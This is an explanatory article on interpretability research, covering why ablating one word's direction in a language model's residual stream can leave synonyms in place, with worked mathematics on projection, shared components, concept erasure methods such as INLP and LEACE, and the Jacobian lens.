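# Why removing one word from a language model's internal state can leave its synonyms in place

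## What it means to remove a word from a model's internal state

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It computes a probability for each possible continuation of the text so far, then a program picks one, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Inside the network, the text is represented only as long lists of numbers, which researchers can change while the model runs. They often delete the part that corresponds to a single word to learn what that part was doing.

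Suppose researchers delete "begin" from a model's internal state. The model may lose the idea of beginning, or it may write "start" instead and continue much as before. The switch to "start" makes it harder to tell what the model depends on, because an experiment that seems to have removed a concept may have removed only one word for it. Several mechanisms inside the network could cause the switch, but so could simple arithmetic, even if the network has no spare copy of the concept.

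### Tokens, layers and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one vector, usually several thousand numbers long, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. At the start of the network, it encodes little more than the identity of the token at that position. Each layer then updates it using attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions, and MLP blocks, which process the information already there. Each block adds its result to the vector rather than overwriting it. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, likens the stream to a communication channel that all the blocks share.

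After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one score per token, called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because all tokens share this denominator, their probabilities add up to one, and lowering one token's probability raises that of every other token.

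### Word directions and the ablation formula

In many experiments, information about a concept behaves approximately like a direction in the space of possible residual stream vectors. Adding a vector that points in that direction strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept. No single number in the residual stream stands for a word such as "begin". A word direction is a vector in the residual stream that is associated with one token and found by a stated method.

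Researchers have to state how they obtained a word's vector, because two methods can give different vectors for the same word. The method that takes the least computation uses the token's own row of the unembedding matrix, W_U, which works reasonably well in late layers but badly in early ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the Jacobian lens, which derives each token's direction from the average effect of activations on the model's present and later outputs. Other researchers record activations on prompts about a concept and subtract the average for other concepts.

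Given a word direction v of length one and a residual stream vector h, ablation replaces h with

h' = h − (h·v)v

The inner product h·v measures how far h extends along v. Multiplying that number by v gives the part of h that lies along v, which the formula subtracts. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part to remove is (1.2, 1.6) and what remains is h' = (0.8, −0.6). The remainder has no component along v, since h'·v = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. If v does not have length one, the subtracted term must be divided by v·v.

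The formula removes only the part of the state that lies along v and leaves everything orthogonal to v unchanged. Because the state has several thousand dimensions, removing this one direction does not guarantee that the concept is gone. Joint ablation removes the whole subspace spanned by several word directions at once.

An experimenter also has to choose the layers at which to ablate. If v is removed at only one layer, later layers can write along it again. Removing it at every layer prevents this, but the model can still write the same information along another direction. The experiment also needs a control, because any disturbance may change the output. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablated a direction that predicted how Meta's Llama model would respond to a class of prompts. The behaviour became less than half as frequent, while removing a random direction of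 equal length changed nothing. A word ablation needs the same comparison, although the predictive direction in this study represented a way of responding rather than a word.

### Which tokens count as the same word

A synonym cluster is the set of tokens that can express the same concept in a given context. It includes ordinary synonyms, such as "begin" and "start", as well as inflections ("began"), spelling variants ("Begin" with a capital), fragments that begin a longer word, and translations.

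Such clusters are easy to find in real output. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, for the currency of China. The model gave "Yuan" a probability of 80%, "Ren" (presumably the start of "Renminbi") 14%, "RMB" 1.8% and "yuan" 0.53%, all names for the same currency. Asked for the Spanish word for "red", it spread its probability over "rojo", "Rojo", the feminine "Roja" and the fragment "Ro".

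"Yen" also appeared in the currency list, at 0.98%, but it does not belong to the cluster. It is a category neighbour, a word for a different thing of the same kind, as "whale" is to "shark". A model that answers "yen" after an ablation still has the idea of an Asian currency, but no longer that of China's currency in particular.

Some words in a cluster are stronger evidence than others. If "began" replaces "begin", this probably shows only that the vocabulary has several entries for one verb. We learn more from a switch to "start", which is neither spelled like "begin" nor a form of the same verb, and perhaps more still from a switch to the French "commencer". Context also matters, because "begin" can replace "start" in "start a meeting" but not in "start a car".

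### What an ablation can do to the output

Removing a word can produce five kinds of result: clean absence, a synonym or other member of the cluster, a category neighbour, a generic continuation, or broken text. Deng and colleagues' tables of the most likely tokens before and after each intervention show several of these. Their method removes more than a single word direction because it sets whole groups of related features to zero. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

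Before the intervention, Gemma gave "Beijing" a 97% probability as the capital of China. With the group of features for China removed, the most likely answers were "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%), all capitals of other countries. "Peking", which had 0.35% before, was not among the five most likely tokens afterwards, so the ablation removed the old name along with the new one. The size of the group probably helped. In related tests that removed one country and strengthened another, the model gave the second country's answer 96% of the time when Deng and colleagues used whole groups, and 83% when they used only the single most influential feature.

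When asked for the Spanish translation of "love", the model's most likely token was "Amor", at 41%. After Deng and colleagues removed the features for the word, no token reached 6%, and the most likely were a quotation mark and the articles "El" and "La", which could open almost any Spanish answer. When they instead removed the features for Spanish and kept those for the word, "Love" rose to 42% and "love" to 14%. The model still expressed the concept, but in English. This isn't evidence that a concept can survive its own removal, because this second test removed only the features for Spanish.

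Ablating features that are active across a large share of all text made the output ungrammatical and nonsensical. Such a result provides little evidence about any one word.

Clean absence is the hardest to establish. Every member of the cluster has to fall to the level expected if the concept had never been there, and the model has to remain fluent and competent at everything else. Deng and colleagues tested the second condition by removing Gemma's features for country facts. The model kept 100% accuracy on tasks with English verbs and 93% on word translation.

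Some results don't fit neatly into any class. When the same team removed "fish" and strengthened another word, the model often produced translations of "sea", "river" or "boat", which are things found near fish rather than synonyms or other animals. The team regards this case as anecdotal.

### A substitute without any redundancy

Redundancy here is how much of a concept's effect remains after some of the directions that carry it are removed. In the simplest case, a model can substitute a synonym without any redundancy, so a synonym in the output is not enough to show it.

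A model filling the gap in "Let us ___ the meeting" might give "begin" a probability of 0.50, "start" 0.30, "commence" 0.05 and all other tokens together 0.15. If we forbid "begin" at the output without changing the model's internal state, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.50. They must sum to one, so each of them doubles. In general, the probability p_i of each remaining token becomes p_i / (1 − p_begin).

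| Token | Before | After blocking "begin" |
|---|---|---|
| begin | 0.50 | 0 |
| start | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| commence | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| everything else | 0.15 | 0.30 |

If the program that picks tokens always takes the most likely one, the output changes from "begin" every time to "start" every time. "Start" was already the second most likely token, so the program picks it once "begin" is ruled out. No layer compensated for the change, though an observer who saw only the text would report a perfect substitution.

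A claim of internal redundancy needs more evidence than a rise in the synonym's probability. One test is whether the ablation changes the ratio of the synonym's probability to that of unrelated tokens. In the example, "start" is twice as likely as everything outside the cluster combined, both before (0.30 to 0.15) and after (0.60 to 0.30). An ablation that caused the model to compensate would raise that ratio, and one that damaged "start" along with "begin" would lower it. If the ratio doesn't change, the experiment has found only what banning one output token would also produce.

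The Beijing result passes this test. If Deng and colleagues had only blocked "Beijing" at the output, the remaining 3% or so of the probability would have grown by a factor of about 33, putting the fragment "Be" near 13% and "Peking" near 12%. "Madrid" was not among the five most likely tokens initially, so it had at most 0.11%, and rescaling could not have raised it above 5%. It reached 39%, so the intervention changed the computation that leads to the answer.

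Another way to avoid the effect of renormalisation is to choose a task in which the removed word never competes for the output. For example, a model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has can use the concept of a spider without writing the word. If the model still answers eight after "spider" is ablated, renormalisation cannot be the reason. However, the model might have reached eight without the concept, so the experiment has to rule that out too.

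### Damaged networks before transformers

The idea that a network might spread one word over many parts is much older than the transformer. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts two ways to store a set of items. A local representation gives each item its own unit, a simple neuron-like element. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many items. The patterns for similar items can overlap. For example, the patterns for chimpanzee, gorilla and gibbon would share a part that encodes what apes have in common, and each would have another part that distinguishes it from the others.

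Their chapter also reports the effect of deleting a unit from such a network. The network mapped 20 three-letter words to meanings, each a random set of features, through 20 middle units that each served many words. After training, it was right 99.9% of the time. Deleting one middle unit typically made errors slightly more common for several words rather than removing a single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those failures it produced the exact meaning of another word.

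Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, took this further to model deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients may read VIEW aloud as "scene" or RIVER as "ocean". The network, as described in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), learned 40 short words from five categories, including animals, foods and body parts. It received letters and produced a pattern over 68 features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "made of metal". The feature units also fed back into themselves, partly through 60 "clean-up" units, so that over several steps a roughly correct pattern settled into the nearest learned pattern, a resting point called an attractor.

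Hinton and Shallice then removed random units or connections, or added noise to the connection strengths. They accepted an output as a word only if it matched that word's pattern closely and matched no other nearly as well. They counted anything else as an omission. An error for CAT could be "dog" (similar in meaning), "cot" (similar in spelling), "rat" (both) or "mug" (neither). With one exception, every type of damage produced errors of meaning more often than random guessing among the 40 words would have.

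Hinton and Shallice counted two words as similar in meaning if they came from the same category, so "dog" for CAT is a category neighbour, not a synonym. Their word list had few, if any, synonyms (CUP and MUG come closest). A network can fail to produce a word and still retain much of its meaning. After one severe lesion, the network gave no acceptable answer on 60% of trials, but in 91.7% of those trials its output was closer to the correct category than to any other, compared with 20% expected by chance.

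The parallel with language models is limited. A lesion destroys units or connections, whereas ablation subtracts a direction from an activation. A transformer also has no direct counterpart to the clean-up loop, since it runs through its layers once for each new token. The old networks show that a system can lose a word and settle on a related one, but not how a transformer would do the same.

Four explanations are available for substitution that goes beyond arithmetic, and more than one may hold at once:

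- Similar words share a common direction, so that removing one word's direction weakens its neighbours too, and the result depends on how much of the shared component is left; *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured an average cosine of 0.50 among 20 concept directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.
- The model holds the concept in many separate directions, one for each word, and those for the other words stay in place when one goes.
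- The model carries meaning apart from wording, so that an ablation can take away a word while the meaning remains and later layers express it with a different word.
- Later parts of the model rebuild what the ablation removed, a form of compensation known as self-repair.

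## Similar words share a common direction

"Begin" and "start" both come before phrases such as "the meeting" and "at noon", so training a language model changes their vectors in similar ways. According to the first explanation, the directions for such words therefore overlap. Each direction is the sum of a component shared by all the similar words and one specific to that word, and the concept is mainly the shared component. Removing "begin" removes some of what supports "start", and the model uses what is left to write "start".

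### Why words used alike get similar vectors

The link between use and geometry is easiest to derive for word embedding models such as word2vec, which are older, simpler networks that give each word one fixed vector. These models learn from co-occurrence, or how often two words appear near each other. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of words i and j compares that frequency with what chance would produce:

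PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a proof by Karkada and colleagues that such models learn the top eigenmodes of a normalised co-occurrence matrix M, which is approximately the PMI matrix. An eigenmode is a vector φ that satisfies Mφ = λφ for some number λ. Its entry for word i is therefore

φ_i = (1/λ) Σ_k M_ik φ_k

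The right-hand side depends on word i only through row i of M, which records how strongly the word co-occurs with every other word. If "begin" and "start" have identical rows, they have identical entries in every eigenmode the model learns, and therefore identical vectors. Their rows can match even if the two words don't appear near each other.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains that the number of dimensions limits how many eigenmodes a model can hold, and that each extra dimension adds a finer one. It also reports that average co-occurrence falls rapidly towards zero as two words get farther apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A reasonable guess is that the coarse modes supply the shared component of a synonym cluster and the fine modes supply the differences between its members.

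A similar argument applies to the unembedding matrix W_U of a language model. Each training step changes a token's row by a weighted sum of context vectors. If the model gives the token probability p in a context, that context's weight is 1 − p when the token came next and −p when it didn't. Two tokens that follow the same contexts equally often therefore receive nearly the same changes.

*Probability Signature* (2025) found that tokens with similar distributions of neighbouring tokens tend to have similar vectors in trained models. For example, "*" or ")" usually followed "/a", "/b", "/c" and similar tokens in the training text. The vectors of these tokens had high cosines with one another, except for "/e", which never occurred in the dataset. Similar use produced this overlap even though the tokens only belong to the same category and are not synonyms, since dividing by a is different from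 dividing by b.

### What one removal leaves for the other words

Suppose the word directions v₁, v₂, … have length one, and every pair has cosine r. We can write each of them as

v_i = √r c + √(1 − r) u_i

where c is the shared component, scaled to length one, and the u_i are unit vectors perpendicular to c and to each other. At r = 0.4 the shared part of each direction has length 0.63 and the word's own part 0.77, so the shared part need not be the longer one.

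If the activation h lies along c, every word in the cluster has the same score, s = h·v_i. Ablating the first word subtracts s v₁ from h, which lowers every other word's score from s to (1 − r)s.

Joint ablation of k words has to bring all k of their scores to zero. Because the words are interchangeable, it subtracts the same multiple b of each direction. An ablated word loses b from its own direction and br from each of the other k − 1, so b = s / (1 + (k − 1)r). A word outside the ablated set loses kbr, which leaves

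s − kbr = s (1 − r) / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Words jointly ablated | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 43% | 11% |
| 5 | 44% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 29% | 13% | 2% |

The percentages show how much of its original score each remaining word keeps. At r = 0.4, an experimenter would have to ablate 29 words to bring the rest below 5%, and many concepts have fewer than 29 words for them. A removal curve, which plots the remaining effect against the number of words removed, would drop steeply and then flatten.

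The relative probability of two tokens depends exponentially on the difference between their logits. If "begin" and "start" both have a logit of 5 and an unrelated token has 0, "start" is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the unrelated token. Ablating "begin" at r = 0.4 reduces the logit of "start" to 3, and the ratio to e³ ≈ 20. The model will still usually write "start", because "begin" now has a logit of 0. But the ratio has fallen by a factor of about seven, whereas banning "begin" at the output would not have changed it. This explanation therefore predicts that the model will substitute a synonym, but that the synonym will also be weakened.

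How much of a neighbour's score survives the ablation depends on the activation h. If "begin" has score s₁, ablating it leaves a neighbour that had score s₂ with s₂ − rs₁. When h points exactly along v₁, the ablation removes all of h, and the score of "start" drops from rs₁ to zero. At r = 0.4, "start" keeps 60% of its score if the two words had equal scores and 20% if "begin" scored twice as high. If "begin" scored more than 2.5 times as high, the ablation makes the score of "start" negative. Substitution should therefore be most common where the two words had similar scores before the ablation. An experimenter could check this by sorting prompts by the gap between the scores.

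### Subtracting each word separately

When removing several words, an experimenter can easily make the mistake of projecting the original h onto each word's direction and subtracting all the projections at once. This would be correct if the directions were perpendicular, but when they overlap, it subtracts the shared component once for every word.

Ablating k words leaves a remaining neighbour with 1 − kr times its original score. For five words at r = 0.4, this multiplier is −1, so the edit reverses the concept instead of removing it. The ablated words go even lower, to −(k − 1)r times their original score.

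| Words removed (r = 0.4) | Neighbour, joint ablation | Neighbour, separate subtraction | Ablated word, separate subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 43% | 20% | −40% |
| 5 | 23% | −100% | −160% |
| 10 | 13% | −300% | −360% |

Because of this error, the edited activation pushes the model away from the concept, which can remove every synonym from the output. The experimenter may then mistake this result for evidence that the cluster held the whole concept.

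Removing the words one after another, and recomputing the projection each time, is better but still wrong. After five such steps at r = 0.4, a remaining neighbour has 0.6⁵, or 8%, of its score, against 23% after joint ablation. Meanwhile the first word removed has drifted to −52%, because each later subtraction also changed its score. The correct procedure places the directions in the columns of a matrix V and subtracts their joint projection:

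h' = h − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh

The matrix VᵀV contains the inner products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. Replacing the directions with a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace gives the same result.

### Overlap that is not shared meaning

The cosine between two words' directions measures everything the directions have in common, which may include more than the words' meaning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which averaging activations over all the tokens of a text gave cosines of about 1.000 for essentially any pair of words, including random pairs. A single early position with very large activations dominated every average, so the paper excluded the first position.

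Directions for different concepts can also overlap considerably, as they did in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, so a cosine of 0.4 or 0.5 between "begin" and "start" isn't enough to show that they share a meaning. For rows of W_U, another reason to subtract the average row first is that this changes every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Antonyms are a harder problem, because "begin" and "end" also appear in similar contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) measured the cosine similarity of synonym pairs and antonym pairs. In Pythia, a family of open models, the similarities differed modestly at the embedding layer and not at all in later layers. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, could still identify antonyms, almost perfectly in Llama. They also identified synonyms in the larger models, but less well.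 The models therefore encode the difference between "begin" and "end", but cosine similarity doesn't show it.

If "end" has the same cosine with "begin" as "start" does, ablating "begin" lowers both by the same amount. The component that "begin" shares with "start" may then represent something like the timing of events rather than beginning. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) found that language models performed poorly on synonymy, and interprets this as evidence against the idea that similarity of use is proportional to similarity of meaning. An experiment on a synonym cluster therefore needs antonyms and category neighbours as controls, as well as unrelated words.

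### Removing the shared part directly

If the concept is mainly one shared component, an experimenter can remove that component instead of removing the synonyms one at a time. In the example above, joint ablation subtracted b times the sum of the k directions, which is a multiple of their average. Ablating only the average direction therefore changes this activation in the same way. The two ablations have different effects if the activation also contains parts specific to individual words.

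Researchers developed this approach, known as linear concept erasure, largely to remove gender from word vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the direction it used, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this for a set number of rounds. To avoid accumulating numerical errors, they recomputed one joint projection from all the classifiers' directions in each round instead of multiplying the successive projections together.

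INLP typically took 10 to 15 rounds to remove gender, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) showed that one projection was enough. The number of rounds therefore doesn't show that the vectors held 10 to 15 copies of gender. The paper's method, mean projection, removes the difference between the average vectors of the classes. On the 150,000 most common words in a set of GloVe embeddings, another kind of fixed word vector, linear classifiers ended at almost the same accuracy, 34.9% after INLP and 34.1% after mean projection.

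INLP was slower because its classifier was a support vector machine, which places its boundary in the widest gap between two classes. Only the points near the gap determine the direction, so most of each class can remain separated after the projection, and the next classifier detects that separation. INLP also improved some measures of the embeddings more than mean projection did, but Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained the same improvements by adding random projections. The number of directions an iterative method removes is therefore a poor estimate of how many copies of a concept a model has.

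*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves exactly when linear erasure succeeds. A concept is linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever the convex loss function. This holds if and only if every class has the same mean vector, or equivalently if every component of the vectors has zero covariance with the label.

If all the class means are equal, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, a linear predictor's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean, and when the means are equal it makes the same prediction at each of them. Conversely, Belrose and colleagues show that if a constant guess is optimal under the usual cross-entropy loss, the class means must be equal.

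Many linear edits make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least on average. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

x' = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where μ is the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix and δ the difference between the class means. Ordinary ablation subtracts a multiple of δ and also uses δ to measure how much to subtract. LEACE subtracts along δ too, but measures with Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot.

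For example, suppose the data have mean zero and variances 4 and 1 along two uncorrelated axes, with δ = (1, 1). Ordinary ablation subtracts (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂)δ, a mean squared change of 2.5. LEACE subtracts (0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂)δ, a mean squared change of 1.6. Both edits make the class means equal. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two methods are identical when the data have zero mean and the same variance in every direction.

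Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of large language models in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, to measure how much the models rely on part-of-speech information.

More recent work focuses on what LEACE damages and what it misses. The eraser SPLINCE also guarantees equal means, but preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label that the user wants to keep. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of one framework and contrasts them with RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the concept and a limited-rank projection to prevent that recovery.

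He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied what happens when the erased concept is associated with a second label. They proved that, if each has two values, any edit that gives the erased concept's two classes the same mean, both overall and within each group of the second label, also removes all linear signal for the second label. They also tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the erased attribute could still be detected within groups after erasure with LEACE.

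If the same holds for text, erasing "begin" across all contexts might leave it detectable within a subset of them, such as contexts about meetings. This has not been shown for synonyms. Belrose and colleagues erased gender and parts of speech, Haghighatkhah and colleagues erased gender, and He and colleagues erased attributes of images. None of the three groups compared removing one word with removing its synonym cluster.

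### When no linear probe can find the concept

Removing one direction can defeat every linear probe for a concept even if the model didn't store the concept in that one direction. This follows from the theorem because two class means always differ along a single line, however the network represents the concept. A rank-one edit (one that removes a single direction) can therefore always make them equal.

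Suppose an activation is zero when the concept of beginning is absent. When it is present, the activation is v₁ ("begin") half the time and v₂ ("start") the other half, with r = 0.4. The class means differ by m = (v₁ + v₂)/2. Ablating the direction of m turns v₁ into (v₁ − v₂)/2 and v₂ into (v₂ − v₁)/2. These average to zero, which is also the mean when the concept is absent, so no linear probe for the concept can beat a constant guess.

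The concept is still intact. In a "begin" context, the activation gives "begin" a score of 0.3 and "start" a score of −0.3, and in a "start" context the scores are reversed. Two units in an MLP block could detect the concept without error. One would be active when the activation points towards v₁ − v₂, the other when it points the opposite way, and neither when the concept is absent. After the rank-one edit, no linear probe could detect the concept, even though this network used two directions for it.

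Trained vectors behave in a similar way. Haghighatkhah and colleagues removed gender so that linear classifiers could no longer identify it, but nonlinear classifiers still did so with 81.6% accuracy after mean projection and 85.0% after INLP. Later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they might be able to use information that a linear probe cannot find.

The theorem behind "defeats every linear probe" concerns average loss, not accuracy, so a linear probe can still classify accurately when the theorem holds. For example, two classes of equal size both have a mean of 0 if every member of the first has the value 0, while 99% of the second have the value 1 and 1% have the value −99. The few extreme values cancel the rest in the second mean, but a cut at 0.5 still classifies 99.5% of the points correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe this weakness of mean projection and propose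 a median that is more robust but takes a lot of computation in many dimensions.

A linear probe trained on the data used to fit LEACE must perform at chance by construction, as He and colleagues point out. Its failure on those data is therefore no evidence that the edit will work on new text, let alone that the model relied on one direction. The model's behaviour would provide better evidence if removing the average direction of a cluster suppressed all its members on new prompts and removing a single word did not.

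### Which words count as close

The derivation takes r as given, but cosines depend on an inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not determine which inner product to use. A model computes the probability of token y from the inner product of a context vector λ and the token's unembedding vector γ(y). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ (the inverse transpose of A times λ) leaves all these products, and therefore every probability, unchanged.

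Rescaling can change the angles between words without changing the model's output. Suppose "begin" has the unembedding vector (1, 1) and "start" has (1, −1), so the two are perpendicular. Multiplying the first coordinate of both vectors by 3 gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. The output stays the same if the first coordinate of the internal state is divided by 3. But in a context where the two words score equally, ablating "begin" with the ordinary formula leaves "start" with its whole score in the original version and 20% of it in the rescaled one.

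This freedom applies to the final context vector. Earlier in the network, most transformers rescale the residual stream by its ordinary length, so applying an arbitrary A there would change what the model computes.

To choose an inner product, Park and colleagues start from concepts that can vary independently. Switching from English to French and switching from male to female are independent, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product as one under which every such pair of concepts is perpendicular. They then assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on the other. This leaves a family of possible inner products, from which they use

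⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot count for less, much as they do in LEACE, although LEACE uses the covariance of the activations.

Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, each defined by pairs of words. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, while those for related concepts, such as concepts concerning verbs, tended to be further from perpendicular. For the prompt "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the largest strength "king" was no longer among the five most likely words.

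For one of the 27 concepts, Park and colleagues paired common words with rarer ones of similar meaning, such as "bad" and "terrible". They found that the differences within these pairs pointed in a more consistent direction than the differences within random pairs. The part of a word's direction that its synonyms don't share is therefore partly systematic. The derivation above simplifies by treating these parts as perpendicular to each other.

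A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method to concepts with no natural opposite, such as being an animal, and to more than 900 concepts from WordNet. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged both papers in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). Using the original code, they found that words for joy were scattered around zero on the axis for sadness, though opposites should fall on the negative side. Categories of random objects, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", looked just as orderly as real categories. Animals also looked just as orderly when the unembedding matrix was random and untrained.

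Golechha and colleagues attribute this to high dimensions and to the transformation, which spreads the vocabulary's vectors apart. The cosine of two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d, about 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions, so chance alone would make concepts nearly perpendicular. If synonyms also moved apart under the causal inner product, r would be close to zero and the first explanation would seem to fail, but only because of the researcher's choice of geometry.

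Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concept directions from one language to another, using 17 models and four language pairs. Aligning the languages with the causal inner product beat plain alignment in 50.3% of cases, compared with 51.0% for a control that assigned the same variances to random directions. The causal inner product's particular directions therefore gave no measurable benefit.

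*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies common measurements by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Any invertible linear change preserves the span of a set of word directions, but only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve the cosines between them. Two researchers who use different inner products can therefore agree on which subspace a synonym cluster spans and still disagree about how close its members are. Joint ablation also depends partly on the inner product, which determines what part of the activation counts as lying outside the subspace.

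Yao and colleagues add that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even when both are lists of the same length. A probe measures an activation, while a steering vector is added to one, so comparing them by cosine assumes an inner product. Acharya and colleagues found that concept directions taken from activations lay mostly where the unembedding vectors vary little, while those taken from the unembedding vectors lay where these vectors vary most. A value of r measured on rows of W_U may therefore be wrong for directions found in activations, so r needs to be measured separately for the J-lens directions used in cluster ablations.

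## A concept as a set of separate word directions

A concept could also remain after one word is removed because several words for it are active at once. In a context about beginnings, the residual stream would contain some of the "begin" and "start" directions and smaller amounts of "began" and "commence". Ablating "begin" sets one of these amounts to zero, and later layers use the others.

As a formula, the activation is

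h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + e

where aᵢ is the amount of word i, which can't be negative, and e is everything else. If all these parts are perpendicular, ablating v₁ removes a₁v₁ and nothing more. "Start" then keeps its whole score, instead of the 60% in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.4.

How removing words changes the model's behaviour depends on how later layers combine them. If those layers add the words' activations, removing five equally active words one at a time reduces the concept's effect in five equal steps. If any one word is enough, behaviour doesn't change until the last one is removed. If the words shared a component, the effect would fall steeply at first and then slowly.

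Most of the evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). In it, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it to read and edit the internal state of Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How the J-lens finds a word's direction

The J-lens looks for the change in an activation that would most raise a word's score, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. For a given layer ℓ, the calculation goes as follows:

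1. Run the model on a short text. Record the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the final residual stream at t and every later position t'.
2. Compute the Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which number i of the final vector changes when number j of the earlier vector changes slightly.
3. Average these matrices over all the positions t and t' and over many texts. The result is a single matrix J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to the training data.
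4. For each word w, multiply the transpose of J_ℓ by the word's unembedding vector u_w, which gives v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w.

The Jacobian for a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of that word in that text. Averaging over many contexts keeps what they have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) adds that u_w differs slightly from the raw row of W_U, because the calculation first folds in the linear parts of the model's final normalisation. The resulting v_w is the direction in which a small step raises the word's score fastest, on average.

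The Jacobian can bring the directions of two words closer together. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and "begin" and "start" have the perpendicular unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). One text gives a Jacobian with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives one with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The average has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which in this simple case are the J-lens directions of the two words. Their cosine is 0.71, while the cosine of the unembedding vectors is 0.

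*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes this overlap in general terms. Every matrix can be written as a set of modes, each of which links one input direction q_i to one output direction p_i with a strength σ_i. A word's J-lens direction is then

v_w = Σ_i σ_i (p_i·u_w) q_i

Every word's direction is a mixture of the same input directions q_i. If a few modes are much stronger than the rest, the directions of most words will overlap, whatever the words mean.

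Early in the network, there seems to be little room for a concept to have separate word directions. Gurnee and colleagues found that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens directions occupy a small subspace and the readouts are mostly noise. From about 38% to 92% of the way through the network, the readouts contain recognisable concepts and the directions spread over most of the residual stream, so a concept could have separate word directions there. The researchers call this band the workspace, by analogy with a theory of human consciousness in which many mental processes read from a shared store.

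### Ranked words and decomposed activations

Researchers compare an activation with the word directions in two ways. One is the ranked readout, which scores every token in the vocabulary and lists those with the highest scores. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), a token's score is the inner product v_w·h divided by a positive number that is the same for all tokens. The order of the list therefore depends only on the inner products.

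The ranked readout overcounts when directions overlap. Suppose h is exactly the "begin" direction, and "begin" and "start" have a cosine of 0.4. "Begin" scores 1, "start" scores 0.4 and an unrelated word scores about 0. "Start" ranks second, although h contains nothing specific to it.

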